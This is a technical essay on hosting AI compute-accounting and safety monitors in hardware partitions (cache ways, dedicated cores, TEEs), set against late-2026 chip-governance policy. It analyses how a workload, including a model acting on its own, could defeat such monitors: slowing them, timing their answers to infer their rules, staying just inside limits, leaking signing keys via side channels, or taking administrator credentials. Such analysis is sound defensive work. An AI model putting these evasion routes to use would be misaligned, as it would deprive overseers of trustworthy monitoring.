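# Hardware resource partitioning as a basis for monitoring and governing AI compute

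## What a monitor on an AI chip has to do, and against whom

Hardware resource partitioning divides a computer chip's working parts among the programs that run on it, reserving a share for each. Server processors and AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as data-centre GPUs) offer it in several forms. Cache partitioning reserves part of a shared on-chip memory store for particular programs. Core partitioning gives a program whole processor cores to itself. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one accelerator into up to seven slices, each with its own arithmetic units and memory. Cloud companies use these features mostly to keep one customer's job from slowing down another's.

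Partitioning may also be useful for governing AI. A regulator, for example, might want a trustworthy record of how much computing an AI company did last month. One way to get it is to put a monitor, a program or circuit that logs activity or checks behaviour, on the company's AI chips. The monitor then shares a chip with the workload, the AI job whose activity it records. Both are in a building that belongs to the operator, the party that runs the machines and has administrator rights on them. The regulator in this example is the verifier, the outside party that has to decide whether to believe the record. A partition might well give the monitor a part of the chip that the workload cannot disturb, but it is much less obvious that it could give the verifier, who did not set it up and cannot see it, a reason to believe the record.

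### Why anyone would meter an AI chip

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators running for weeks or months. The total amount of calculation, which policy writers call compute, is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons for regulating compute. Outsiders can detect a big training run because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity, states can restrict who buys advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Training data and algorithms are harder to detect, restrict and count.

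A government might want the count to learn whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold, or whether a data centre abroad is renting chips to a customer it is not allowed to serve. Parties to an AI treaty would want it to check each other's compliance, as parties to arms treaties do by counting missiles. Developers and cloud companies would want it to bill customers by use and to detect stolen computing time. A company that lets a model write and run programs would also want to know when the model runs something nobody asked for.

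Much of this monitoring needs nothing new on the chip. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, hardware types, power draw and network traffic, and Ansari rates those records as usable today. However, each provider has records only of its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centre has no provider to report on it. On-chip metering could in principle cover those cases, but Ansari puts it in a lower category, for technically plausible ideas without working prototypes.

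The word "monitoring" covers three jobs, and a design that does one of them well can be useless for another.

A monitor's simplest task is to log how much work the chip did, when, and perhaps for which program. A cloud company that trusts its own machines and staff needs only this log.

A verifier also needs reason to believe that genuine metering produced the log and that nobody edited it afterwards. The standard tool is a digital signature. The chip signs each record with a secret key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Attested accounting is a record of compute use that a verifier can check in this way.

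A monitor that watches a running model has to judge whether the model's behaviour is bad, and raise an alarm or halt the job if it is. Counting operations is almost no help with this, since a model may use the same number to write a sonnet as to write malicious code. The monitor needs access to at least some of the model's inputs and outputs, its internal activity, or the commands it sends to other programs.

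### The parts of the machine

A processor core carries out a program's instructions, and a modern server processor has dozens of cores or more. Cores are far faster than main memory, so the chip keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memory stores close to the cores. The smallest caches belong to a single core, but many cores usually share the largest. A program that fills the shared cache pushes out another program's data, which slows the second program's next reads. By timing those reads, the second program can also infer something about what the first was doing. A side channel is a path like this, through which one program can get information about another from timing, heat or other effects of shared hardware.

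An accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units, its own fast memory, and some management circuitry. An ordinary server processor beside it, called the host, loads the program, supplies the data and launches each batch of work. A monitor can therefore run on the host, where it can observe the jobs being sent, or on the accelerator, where the arithmetic happens. What the monitor can observe, and which attackers it must withstand, depend on where it runs.

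Processors rank the software that runs on them by privilege level. An application has the lowest rank and can touch only the memory that the operating system allots to it. The operating system ranks higher, and the hypervisor, which divides one machine into several virtual machines that each act like a separate computer, ranks higher still. Software can ordinarily read and change anything ranked below it. Firmware is vendor software built into a chip. It runs between the operating system and the hardware, starts the hardware up, and on an accelerator also handles tasks such as scheduling and power management. Most partitions are settings that privileged software writes into the chip, and any software that can write those settings can usually change them later.

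In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor blocks higher-ranked software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from accessing a protected program's memory, and typically encrypts that memory as well. A customer can then run a program on a machine without having to trust the machine's administrator. When the protected program is a whole virtual machine, it is usually called a confidential VM. The hypervisor still controls when the protected code runs on a core, and can keep it from running at all.

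Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about the firmware and software it is running. As the machine starts, each stage of code computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next before handing over control. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the verifier compares the list with the one it expects. This depends on the chip's root of trust, the keys and first code on which every later check relies, and more broadly on the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. A good attestation identifies the code on one chip, but it does not show that the code is free of bugs or give any information about other chips.

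### The state of the law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's developer then has additional duties, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer supplies the compute figure. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical means of checking whether a figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed all its training runs. The British arrangement is voluntary. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American one, a 2023 executive order that required reporting of large training runs and large clusters. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ because frontier training runs have grown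 so fast, but the EU would still rely just as much on developers to report their own compute.

American lawmakers have since concentrated on where chips are and who rents them. The bill that comes closest to governing the hardware itself is the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in Congress in May 2025 and is not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Two related measures accompany it: the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and remote access to them, and the Match Act, which would cover chipmaking equipment. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

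A June version of the Chip Security Act has little to do with metering. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Commerce Department require every exported AI chip to have a "chip security mechanism". The term is defined so loosely that it covers a periodic stock-take at the customer's site, a location check by network signal, or a periodic "attestation" from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. (This attestation is a company's statement about its inventory, not a chip's signed statement about its firmware.) All these methods check whether somebody has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States. However, within two years of enactment the department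 would have to study enhancements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips, and it could later make some of them compulsory.

Even location tracking met resistance on technical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Knowing roughly where a chip is should be much easier than knowing what it has been computing, so this dispute makes a quick mandate for monitoring computation seem less likely.

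One American rule already in force does depend on how chips are used. Since 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. At Nvidia's published speed for its H100 accelerator, that is about 750 chips. The rule still applies if the data centre changes its tenants after the chips arrive. It does not rely on a usage log, because its threshold concerns capacity, which a data centre can work out from its inventory and its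 list of customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department expects exporters to keep, as evidence, records of the data centre's checks on who its customers are and who owns them.

The closest thing to compulsory telemetry is a company policy. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out accelerators to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software is an open-source agent that runs on the customer's servers, reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia-managed cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, it also cryptographically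 attests that the hardware is genuine and its configuration is intact. Nvidia's stated purpose is to establish which chips are where.

Neither the EU AI Act nor the American export rules require anyone to log a chip's use on the chip, and neither would the Chip Security Act in its June wording. For now, a protected on-chip log would serve a law or treaty that does not exist yet. That could change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to include audits of AI systems that help to build new models. Those auditors would presumably want a log they could trust.

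### Three protections that are easy to confuse

A monitor may need three security properties: confidentiality, meaning its secrets stay hidden; integrity, meaning its code and records stay unaltered; and availability, meaning it keeps running. A hardware feature can provide one of these without helping the other two. Reserving a share of cache for the monitor helps availability by limiting how much a workload can slow it down, but it does not stop privileged software from overwriting the monitor's memory. Encrypting that memory keeps the monitor's secrets from the administrator but does not prevent the administrator from switching the monitor off.

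A usage log mainly needs integrity and availability. Hiding its contents from the operator matters less, because the operator usually knows what ran. The operator must not be able to change an entry, or to stop the monitor from midnight to six every night and submit an intact log of the other eighteen hours. Numbering the records and signing one at fixed intervals helps expose such interruptions, because a missing interval leaves a gap that the verifier can ask about. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a crash.

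The log's signing key must stay secret, even though the log's contents need not. Anyone who copies the key, which is typically 32 bytes long, can write a false log on another computer, and the false log will pass every check the verifier makes. A side channel that leaks only those few bytes can therefore completely destroy the log's integrity.

A safety monitor may need all three protections. If a model can find out what the monitor checks for, it can keep its behaviour just inside the limits, so the detection rules may have to stay secret. Secrecy matters less for a simple public rule, such as a ban on all network connections. If the model can alter the monitor's verdict, the monitor provides no protection. The monitor must also be fast. A usage record is still useful if it arrives a minute late, but an alarm that sounds a minute after the model has sent off stolen files is too late to prevent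 the theft. A workload may therefore be able to defeat a safety monitor just by slowing it down.

### Four adversaries

Ansari sorts the opponents of governance hardware into commercial firms, non-state groups and states. Sorting them by their access is more useful for judging a partition, because a partition works at one level of the machine and stops only attacks from below that level.

The weakest adversary is the workload's own code. It runs with low privilege and has no physical access to the hardware, but it chooses what to compute and when and how heavily to use shared memory, and it can time its own operations. A model acting on its own is also in this category if it can write and run programs. To gain more privilege, such an adversary needs a bug, a stolen password or a careless configuration.

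An operator with administrator rights sets up the partition and controls the operating system and usually the hypervisor. It can restart machines, reinstall old firmware with known vulnerabilities, and decide which servers run the monitor. An agent like Nvidia's is exposed to this adversary because it runs on the operator's own servers. The operator can stop the agent, and whether it can feed the agent false readings depends on how much of each reading the chip itself signs. A model running as a workload can also gain the operator's powers if it obtains an administrator's credentials, so the two adversaries are not fully separate.

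An operator with physical access can open the server and attach probes to the wires between processor and memory, disturb the chip's voltage or clock to make it skip an instruction, or swap components. Anyone who owns a data centre has this access, but vendors' security claims for TEEs commonly exclude at least some physical attacks.

The strongest adversary is a state with a chip laboratory. Its engineers can strip the packaging from a chip, photograph the circuits, rewire them with an ion beam and try to read out the keys, and they can ruin many chips while they learn how. Ansari argues that the right standard against such an adversary is tamper evidence, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, where a seal shows whether somebody has opened a container. It seems sensible to give up the impossible standard of keeping such an adversary out, but a seal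 is useful only if an inspector is allowed to examine it.

### The argument in five premises

The claim at issue is that a monitor in a hardware partition, on the same chip as an AI workload, can give a verifier enough reason to believe its reports. The full claim depends on five premises.

1. The partition keeps the workload from reading, altering or starving the monitor.
2. Nobody can change the partition unnoticed, and a verifier can check that it is in place.
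3. The chip withstands attack by its owner.
4. The log covers all the compute that the operator used.
5. The monitor sees enough to judge.

The premise about the workload includes all three protections, and a hardware feature may provide one but not another. Of the five premises, it is the only one that partitioning alone is meant to secure. Checking the partition requires attestation, and much depends on whether the chip's signed statement includes the partition settings or only the firmware. The premise about the owner involves physical attacks, against which strong packaging and key storage matter more than any division of cache or cores.

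Coverage is a separate problem that no property of a single chip can solve. If an operator has 10,000 metered accelerators and 2,000 unmetered ones, all equally fast and equally busy, it can produce an authentic log that omits a sixth of its computation. Splitting a training run among several cloud providers similarly hides the run's total size unless someone adds up the logs.

There is some evidence that a monitor can see enough to tell AI training apart from other kinds of computing, which is easier than judging whether a model's behaviour is dangerous. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training jobs with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips were. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the job, which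 is the case a verifier would worry about.

Not every user of a monitor needs all five premises. A developer watching its own model trusts itself as operator and owner, so it does not need a proof for outsiders. It does need to know whether the workload can interfere with the monitor and whether the monitor can recognise trouble. A regulator who only wants an accurate total can use a monitor that cannot interpret what the model is doing, but must be sure of the operator and of coverage. A treaty partner must also assume an adversary with a chip laboratory. The same partition on the same chip could therefore be good enough for the developer and almost useless to the treaty partner.

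## Cache partitioning on server processors

A monitor that runs on the host shares the host's largest cache with any workload code that also runs there, such as data loaders or programs that a model has written. Server processors from Intel and AMD, and many built to Arm's designs, can partition that cache. Researchers have spent about a decade attacking such partitions and trying to build defences on them. As a result, whether a partition can keep a workload from reading, altering or starving a monitor is better documented for caches than for most other resources.

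### How software divides a cache

A cache holds data in lines, usually of 64 bytes each. When a core needs a line that is not in the cache, the hardware fetches it from main memory and stores it in the cache. Searching the whole cache on every read would take too long, so each line can go in only a few places. Part of the line's address selects a small group of slots, called a set, and the line can go into any slot in that set. A cache with 12 slots per set has 12 ways. It is like a table with thousands of rows, one per set, and 12 columns, one per way. The address determines the row, and the hardware chooses the column. When a set is full, the hardware evicts the line it predicts will be needed least, based on a few bits of replacement state that roughly record which slots were used recently.

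Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) reserves columns of this table. Intel's guide to the feature (2016) describes how the operating system or hypervisor uses it. The software first checks whether the processor supports CAT. It then sets up several classes of service and gives each one a bitmask, a string of ones and zeros with one digit per way. A one means that programs in that class may place new lines in that way. The software assigns every thread (one running sequence of instructions) to a class. Each time it puts a different thread on a core, it writes that thread's class number into a register on the core. Whenever the thread then brings a new line into the cache, the hardware puts the line in one of the ways that the mask permits.

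The masks of two classes may overlap, and Intel notes that overlap often gives better total throughput. In *A Closer Look at Intel Resource Director Technology (RDT)*, Sohal, Bechtel and colleagues (2022) tested two Xeon processors with 16 classes each. After a reset, every mask is all ones, so the cache is not partitioned until software changes the masks, which it can do while programs run.

Arm's version is called Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM). According to Arm's *Learn the architecture*, a core or other requester attaches a partition identifier to each memory request, and the caches and memory controllers that handle the request apply the limits for that identifier. Arm's specification for those components includes a bitmap of cache portions, similar to CAT's mask, and minimum and maximum limits on cache capacity and memory bandwidth. Chipmakers may build only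 some of these controls.

AMD's server processors have a feature much like CAT, with classes and way masks, as part of AMD's Platform Quality of Service extensions. The main difference is that an AMD server processor usually has several last-level caches, each serving its own group of cores, and a mask divides only one of them. If the monitor and the workload run on different groups of cores, they do not share a last-level cache.

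The level of software that controls a partition varies by product. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, a 2025 comparison of ways to partition the cache shared by a cluster of Arm cores, required modifying the chip's firmware before the Linux kernel could set the partitions.

### A monitor with two ways out of twelve

Suppose a server processor has a 36 MB last-level cache with 12 ways, so each way holds 3 MB. The administrator gives the two lowest ways to the monitor and the other ten to the workload. Software usually writes the masks in hexadecimal, where each digit after the "0x" stands for four binary digits.

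| Program | Mask | Mask in binary | Ways | Cache space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0x003 | 0000 0000 0011 | 2 | 6 MB |
| Workload | 0xFFC | 1111 1111 1100 | 10 | 30 MB |

The two masks have no set bits in common, so neither program should be able to evict the other's cache lines by loading its own data. Even if the workload streams terabytes through its 30 MB, the monitor will still have its 6 MB, which is probably plenty for a program that only keeps a usage log.

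The monitor now has two slots per row instead of 12. If it constantly uses three lines that fall in the same row, they will keep pushing each other out even when most of the 6 MB is empty. Sohal and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of crowding by giving one core six ways and having it read through a buffer repeatedly while other cores wrote heavily to main memory. Without CAT, as many as 80 per cent of the core's reads missed the cache once enough other cores were busy. With CAT, on an Ice Lake Xeon released in 2021, the miss rate stayed the same however many cores were busy. It was close to zero for small buffers and about 20 per cent for a buffer as large as the partition.

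CAT increased the miss rate on that chip when no other core was active. With a 20 MB buffer, the miss rate was zero without a partition and about 13 per cent with a 24 MB partition, which should have been large enough to hold the buffer. The likely explanation is that too much data fell in the same cache rows. When Sohal and colleagues switched the operating system's memory pages from 4 KB to 1 GB, which spreads data more evenly over the rows, the worst miss rate on the Ice Lake chip fell from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

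CAT worked much less well on an older Xeon, a Cascade Lake model from 2019. It held the miss rate steady until about 11 other cores were busy, after which misses climbed almost as steeply as they had without a partition. Larger pages did not fix this. Sohal and colleagues also note that, according to Intel's published list of faults, some memory-intensive programs can take more of the cache than their allocation. A training job's data loaders, running on dozens of cores, could be such programs. Anyone who relies on CAT to protect a monitor would need to test the particular processor model under a heavy load, since isolation can fail even when the masks are correct.

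*Hardware-Level QoS Enforcement Features* (2025), a survey of such controls, describes Intel's Data Direct I/O feature, which lets network hardware write incoming data straight into the last-level cache without going through main memory. A thread's class of service does not govern those writes. On many Xeons they go by default into the two highest-numbered ways, which in this example belong to the workload. A monitor with the mask 0xC00 would still be assigned 6 MB but would share all of it with network traffic, which can be very heavy in a training cluster. The processor can report which ways other hardware may use, so the administrator can check before choosing the masks.

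### Why CAT is not a security barrier

CAT controls only where a new line goes. When a core looks for a line, the hardware checks all 12 slots in the row, including those in ways that belong to other classes. This improves speed because two programs that use the same library can share one cached copy of it. It also leaks information, because if the monitor and the workload can both access the same memory, the workload can time a read of it, and a fast read suggests that the monitor used it recently.

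Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues (2018), in *DAWG*, identify two further gaps. First, a program can order the processor to flush a line that it shares with another program, even if the line sits in the other program's ways. The workload could therefore slow the monitor a little as well as spy on it. Second, CAT does not divide the replacement state, so a hit in one partition can change the bits that decide which line the hardware evicts in another. Information can therefore cross the boundary even between programs that share no memory. The paper demonstrates this second gap with a worked example on a four-way cache but does not measure how many bits per second it could carry.

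These leaks might also reveal something about the workload to a regulator's monitor, so an operator with trade secrets could reasonably object to an outsider's program that can time its training job.

CAT can still form part of a defence. *A Novel Scheduling Framework Leveraging Hardware Cache Partitioning for Cache-Side-Channel Elimination* (Sprabery, Bobba and colleagues, 2017) describes one for cloud servers, built on an Intel chip that allowed only four partitions. By their analysis, putting two customers on different cores and in different partitions stops either from learning about the other by watching its own cache lines get evicted. Information can still leak through shared memory or between customers who share a partition, so the system prevents customers from sharing memory pages, clears cached data when a core switches customers, and schedules jobs so that customers using the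 same partition take turns. The clearing is awkward because no instruction exists to clear a single partition. The design also assumes that the server's kernel is trustworthy, which a treaty partner could not assume about an operator's machine.

Sources disagree on whether CAT is a defence against side-channel attacks. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of side-channel attacks on memory, lists it as one. Wieczorkiewicz, Branco and Lee (2024) tested it directly in *On the Effectiveness of Intel’s CAT as a Side-Channel Mitigation Technology* and concluded that it is not effective. They also report that Intel confirmed it does not intend CAT as a mitigation for side channels in the last-level cache. Intel's guide is consistent with this, as its examples are about giving priority to important programs and containing "noisy neighbors", which are programs that use too much cache by accident.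 CAT can work well for those purposes and still be a poor security boundary, because a spy, unlike a noisy neighbour, looks for a way round the partition.

### Stricter caches

DAWG (Dynamically Allocated Way Guard) is a cache design meant to serve as a security boundary. Each protection domain (a group of programs that trust each other) has two masks. One restricts which ways its new lines can go into, as in CAT, and the other restricts which ways its reads can find a line in. If the monitor has a line in its own ways, the workload's read of the same address misses and goes to main memory. DAWG also divides the replacement state between domains and confines flushes to the domain that issued them. As a result, one domain's cache hits and misses do not depend on what any other domain does.

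DAWG adds only 24 bits of storage per hardware thread, up to 256 bits per cache, and one more logic gate on the path of each read. The larger drawback is that each program gets less cache, which can slow it down. Kiriansky and colleagues simulated an eight-core processor and found that programs from a standard parallel benchmark suite ran at most 2 per cent slower with half of the last-level cache, while graph-processing programs ran up to 15 per cent slower. Reserving one way out of 16 for the operating system did not slow most programs, but one graph program ran 30 per cent slower when its data was just small enough to fit in the full cache. These slowdowns come from partitioning in general. When the domains share no data, DAWG performs almost identically to CAT, so its added confidentiality slows programs very little.

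DAWG forbids memory that two domains can both write to, which could be awkward for a monitor. Such memory might well be useful, for instance for a queue in which the workload writes commands and the monitor marks each one as approved. With strict partitions, each side would hold its own cached copy of the queue. The hardware would have to update one copy whenever the other changed, and the timing of those updates would reveal each domain's activity to the other.

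Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data*, argue that this problem has kept partitioned caches from being widely used as a defence. They propose partitioning only the cache's tags, which record the addresses it holds, while keeping a single shared copy of the data. If a program requests a line listed only in another partition's tags, the hardware delays the response to take as long as a read from main memory. In simulation, the design needed 2.8 per cent more last-level cache storage and ran within 0.3 per cent of DAWG's speed on standard benchmarks.

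Writes to shared lines still leak some timing information in this design, and the operating system can choose how much to tolerate. The default limit is 100 revealing events per millisecond on each memory page, after which the hardware switches that page to a slower mode that stops the leak. In stress tests made up almost entirely of writes to shared data, the overhead reached 23 per cent. That limit may be fine for a command queue, but it is high for a 256-bit signing key, so the monitor should keep its key off any page that the workload can access.

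Other designs scatter lines unpredictably around the cache instead of partitioning it, so that an attacker cannot tell which of its own lines compete with the victim's. *Addendum* (2025), a follow-up to an evaluation of such randomised designs, finds that programs competing for the same cache still leak information that depends on cryptographic keys. It recommends separating the programs, even though this reduces speed.

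Most of these designs protect only one level of cache. In *TEE-SHirT*, Arıkan, Farrell and colleagues (2024) argue that the middle level also needs a partition if programs take turns on a core. Clearing the smallest cache at each switch slowed their test programs by no more than 2 per cent, but clearing the middle one slowed them by between 6 and 53 per cent, even with switches only every 25 milliseconds. Their design therefore partitions the middle and last levels and clears only the smallest. The hardware manages the partition records and hides them from the operating system, since Arıkan and colleagues assume that both the operating system and the hypervisor may be hostile. This is much closer to a verifier's situation than DAWG's assumption that the operating system will set the masks correctly. But they do not directly address denial of service, so the design does not guarantee that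 a protected monitor keeps running.

DAWG and the two later designs exist only as simulations and research prototypes, so a monitor on today's servers would have to use CAT, MPAM or AMD's equivalent.

### What the masks leave shared

The processor uses a cache directory to track which cores hold a line in their private caches, so that a write by one core reaches the others. The directory has limited room, and when it drops the entry for a line, the core that holds the line must also remove it from its private cache. Programs on different cores therefore compete for space in the directory even when their masks do not overlap.

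Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues tested whether CAT closes this route. They ran two virtual machines on a Skylake Xeon with an 11-way, 33 MB cache and gave seven ways to one machine and four to the other. The machines shared no cores or memory, but they could still pass messages through a covert channel, which is like a side channel except that two programs use it on purpose. CAT made the channel's set-up phase 10 to 20 per cent slower but did not change its quality or bandwidth once it was running.

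This result shows that a path exists, so the partition cannot be called leak-proof. It does not show how quickly a monitor would leak a key by accident, because the sender in the experiment was trying to communicate. The processor is also several generations old. *A Systematic Evaluation of Novel and Existing Cache Side Channels* (2025) finds that in two newer Xeon generations, Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids, the arrangement of the last-level cache allows leaks through eviction between cores only in rare cases. Programs on different cores still slow each other down when they use the cache at the same moment, and an attacker can reliably use that delay instead. The evaluation did not test CAT. There seems to be no public test that repeats Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues' experiment on these newer chips, or that tries MPAM as a defence, so it is unknown how well either would resist the attack.

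The wiring between cores, caches and memory also leaks information. On many Intel chips this interconnect is a ring, and a core's requests take slightly longer when another core's traffic is on the same stretch. Paccagnella, Luo and Fletcher (2021), in *Lord of the Ring(s)*, used these delays to build a covert channel that carried up to 4.14 million bits per second. It needed no shared memory and no competition for cache space, so way masks do not stop it. Compromised code inside the monitor could send out a 256-bit signing key in about 60 microseconds at that rate.

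Paccagnella and colleagues also recovered secrets from programs that were not cooperating. They extracted bits of secret keys from vulnerable implementations of the cryptographic methods RSA and EdDSA, and detected precisely when a user pressed keys. Signing code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the secret key should resist the key extraction, and a monitor's author can choose to use such code. Both test machines had desktop processors, one with four cores and the other with eight. Large Xeons such as Cascade Lake arrange their cores in a mesh, so the measured rates do not apply directly to them, although programs on a mesh also share links.

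Memory bandwidth probably affects a monitor's speed more than either of these. All the cores share the same connections to main memory, and reserving cache does not reserve bandwidth on them. In the Ice Lake tests by Sohal and colleagues, the protected core's throughput fell as its neighbours got busier, even though its miss rate did not change, because each miss had to compete for main memory. With 1 GB pages, there were hardly any misses and throughput held up.

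Intel's Memory Bandwidth Allocation throttles a class's memory traffic in steps of 10 per cent, though Sohal and colleagues could not determine from the documentation what the percentages refer to. The Cascade Lake version appears to add a fixed delay to every request that leaves a core's private caches, so it also slows requests that the shared cache could have served. The Ice Lake version measures traffic to main memory and adjusts the throttling to meet a target. Sohal and colleagues judge CAT's results "promising" but write that the bandwidth control "has much room for improvement". Even if it worked perfectly, it would only cap the workload's bandwidth, which is weaker than guaranteeing the monitor a share. MPAM defines a minimum-bandwidth setting, which chipmakers can choose to include.

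How much this hurts depends on the monitor's job. A program that keeps a usage log rereads the same small set of data, so with large pages it may rarely need main memory. A safety monitor has to read whatever the model has just produced, which is always new to it. CAT's leakiness helps here because the monitor can read the new data directly from the workload's ways, whereas a strict DAWG partition would make it fetch that data from main memory.

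### What a monitor gains from reserved cache

Cache partitioning most clearly improves the monitor's availability. On a processor where CAT works as documented, the workload cannot evict a small monitor from the last-level cache, and large pages make that protection quite strong. A workload with enough cores can still slow a monitor that depends on main memory. CAT's masks also do not affect whether the monitor gets time on a core.

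Cache partitioning only partly protects confidentiality. Using separate ways, with no shared memory, removes the most familiar kind of cache leak between cores, but leaks through the directory, the interconnect and the replacement state remain. Even a perfect cache partition would leave another leak, which Kiriansky and colleagues describe for operating-system calls and which also applies to a safety monitor. If the workload must wait for the monitor to approve each command, it can learn something about the monitor's rules by timing the answers, because the monitor answers faster when the rules it needs are already in its own cache. The monitor could prevent this by delaying every answer to match the slowest, but that would noticeably slow a busy system.

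Cache partitioning contributes to integrity only by helping to protect the signing key, since a leaked key allows forgery. A cached line is a copy of data in main memory, and the processor checks page tables, which the operating system maintains, to determine whether a program may write to it. The page tables therefore control whether the workload can write to the monitor's log, whether or not the cache is partitioned. For secrets at known locations, such as a key, Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues mention a partial remedy: marking that memory as uncacheable so that no copy enters the cache.

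## Giving the monitor its own processor cores

Cache masks still let the monitor and the workload share a core, where each program can leave traces that the other can read in many places besides the cache. Core partitioning avoids these leaks by giving the monitor its own dedicated cores. Reserving one core for a usage log takes up little of a large server's capacity. Keeping all other software off that core is harder, because the operating system and the hypervisor normally run on every core, and the operator controls both.

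### What a core keeps to itself

Each core has its own first-level cache and often its own second-level cache. It also has its own translation buffer, which stores where a program's data is in physical memory, and its own branch predictor, which predicts which way a program will go at each decision point. Several smaller buffers in each core hold reads and writes still in progress. The cores still share the last-level cache, the interconnect and the memory controllers.

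Many processors can run two threads on one core at once. The threads share most of the core's internal parts, so the monitor needs both threads on its core.

These internal parts matter mainly because of transient execution. A core predicts the outcome of a decision in a program and runs ahead before the outcome is known. If the prediction was wrong, the core discards the results, but the changes that work made to its caches remain. Suppose a wrong prediction makes the core read a secret byte and then load one of 256 cache lines, chosen by the value of that byte. The core discards the byte, but the line stays in the cache. An attacker who times a read of each of the 256 lines will find one that is fast, and its position reveals the byte. Researchers published the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018.

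Vendors have responded to each new attack with its own fix, and together these fixes slow systems down. *Quarantine* (Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues, 2023) reports that basic operating-system tasks on a Xeon server took almost twice as long with Ubuntu's default fixes as with none. The fixes also protect only against known attacks.

### How many flaws cross from one core to another

*Sharing is leaking* (Castes and Baumann, 2024) gives a timeline of the flaws, including transient-execution attacks and ordinary design bugs, that have broken security isolation on Intel, AMD and Arm processors since 2018. More than 30 of these flaws could not be exploited from a different core, although many could be exploited from the other thread of the same core. Only one cross-core leak was serious enough for the processor's vendor to issue a security advisory and cloud companies to apply a fix.

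That exception was CrossTalk, from 2020. A few unusual instructions fetch their results through a staging buffer that several cores share, and CrossTalk let a program on one core read what the buffer had recently delivered to another. One of those instructions, RDRAND, supplies random numbers. This is serious for a monitor that signs its log, because some common signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the signing key. Intel fixed the flaw by updating the processor's internal code to clear the buffer.

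Another attack, NetSpectre, could run from a different machine because it timed network traffic. In a cloud setting it leaked fewer than 10 bits per hour, so leaking a 256-bit key would take more than a day.

Hertogh and colleagues reached a similar result using Intel's own classification instead. Of 27 known transient-execution attacks on Intel processors, 24 leak data from inside a core. This is probably because the parts that do the guessing are also the ones that most affect speed, so designers put them as close as possible to the arithmetic circuits, which means each core gets its own copy.

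The two counts have limits as evidence for a monitor. They leave out attacks that only measure competition for shared hardware, such as the cache-directory and interconnect channels. They also end in 2024 and 2023, so neither covers flaws disclosed in 2025 or 2026. A single new flaw like CrossTalk would be enough to expose a key, however many other flaws leak data only within a core.

Separate cores also do not stop an attacker from making the monitor leak its secrets. The attacker sends the monitor an input that makes its core mispredict, access a secret and leave a trace in hardware that both cores share. This works only if the monitor's program contains a suitable sequence of instructions. According to Hertogh and colleagues, the last-level cache is the only shared hardware that practical attacks have used to carry the trace. A usage log that takes no input from the workload gives an attacker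 little opportunity to do this, but a safety monitor continually reads the workload's output, so its author would have to check the code for such sequences.

### Moving the hypervisor to another core

Administrators can already configure an operating system to run a program only on certain cores. This keeps other applications off the monitor's core, but the operating system's kernel (its central, most privileged part) still runs there whenever the monitor makes a system call or a device sends an interrupt.

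Hertogh and colleagues' system, Quarantine, moves privileged software to its own cores. They first tried to separate the Linux kernel from ordinary programs. After two person-years, only a few dozen of the kernel's functions worked reliably, and even the simplest request took about 18 times as long as usual. Separating the hypervisor from its virtual machines took only five months and 523 lines of code. It therefore seems better to put a monitor in its own virtual machine than to run it as a program beside the workload.

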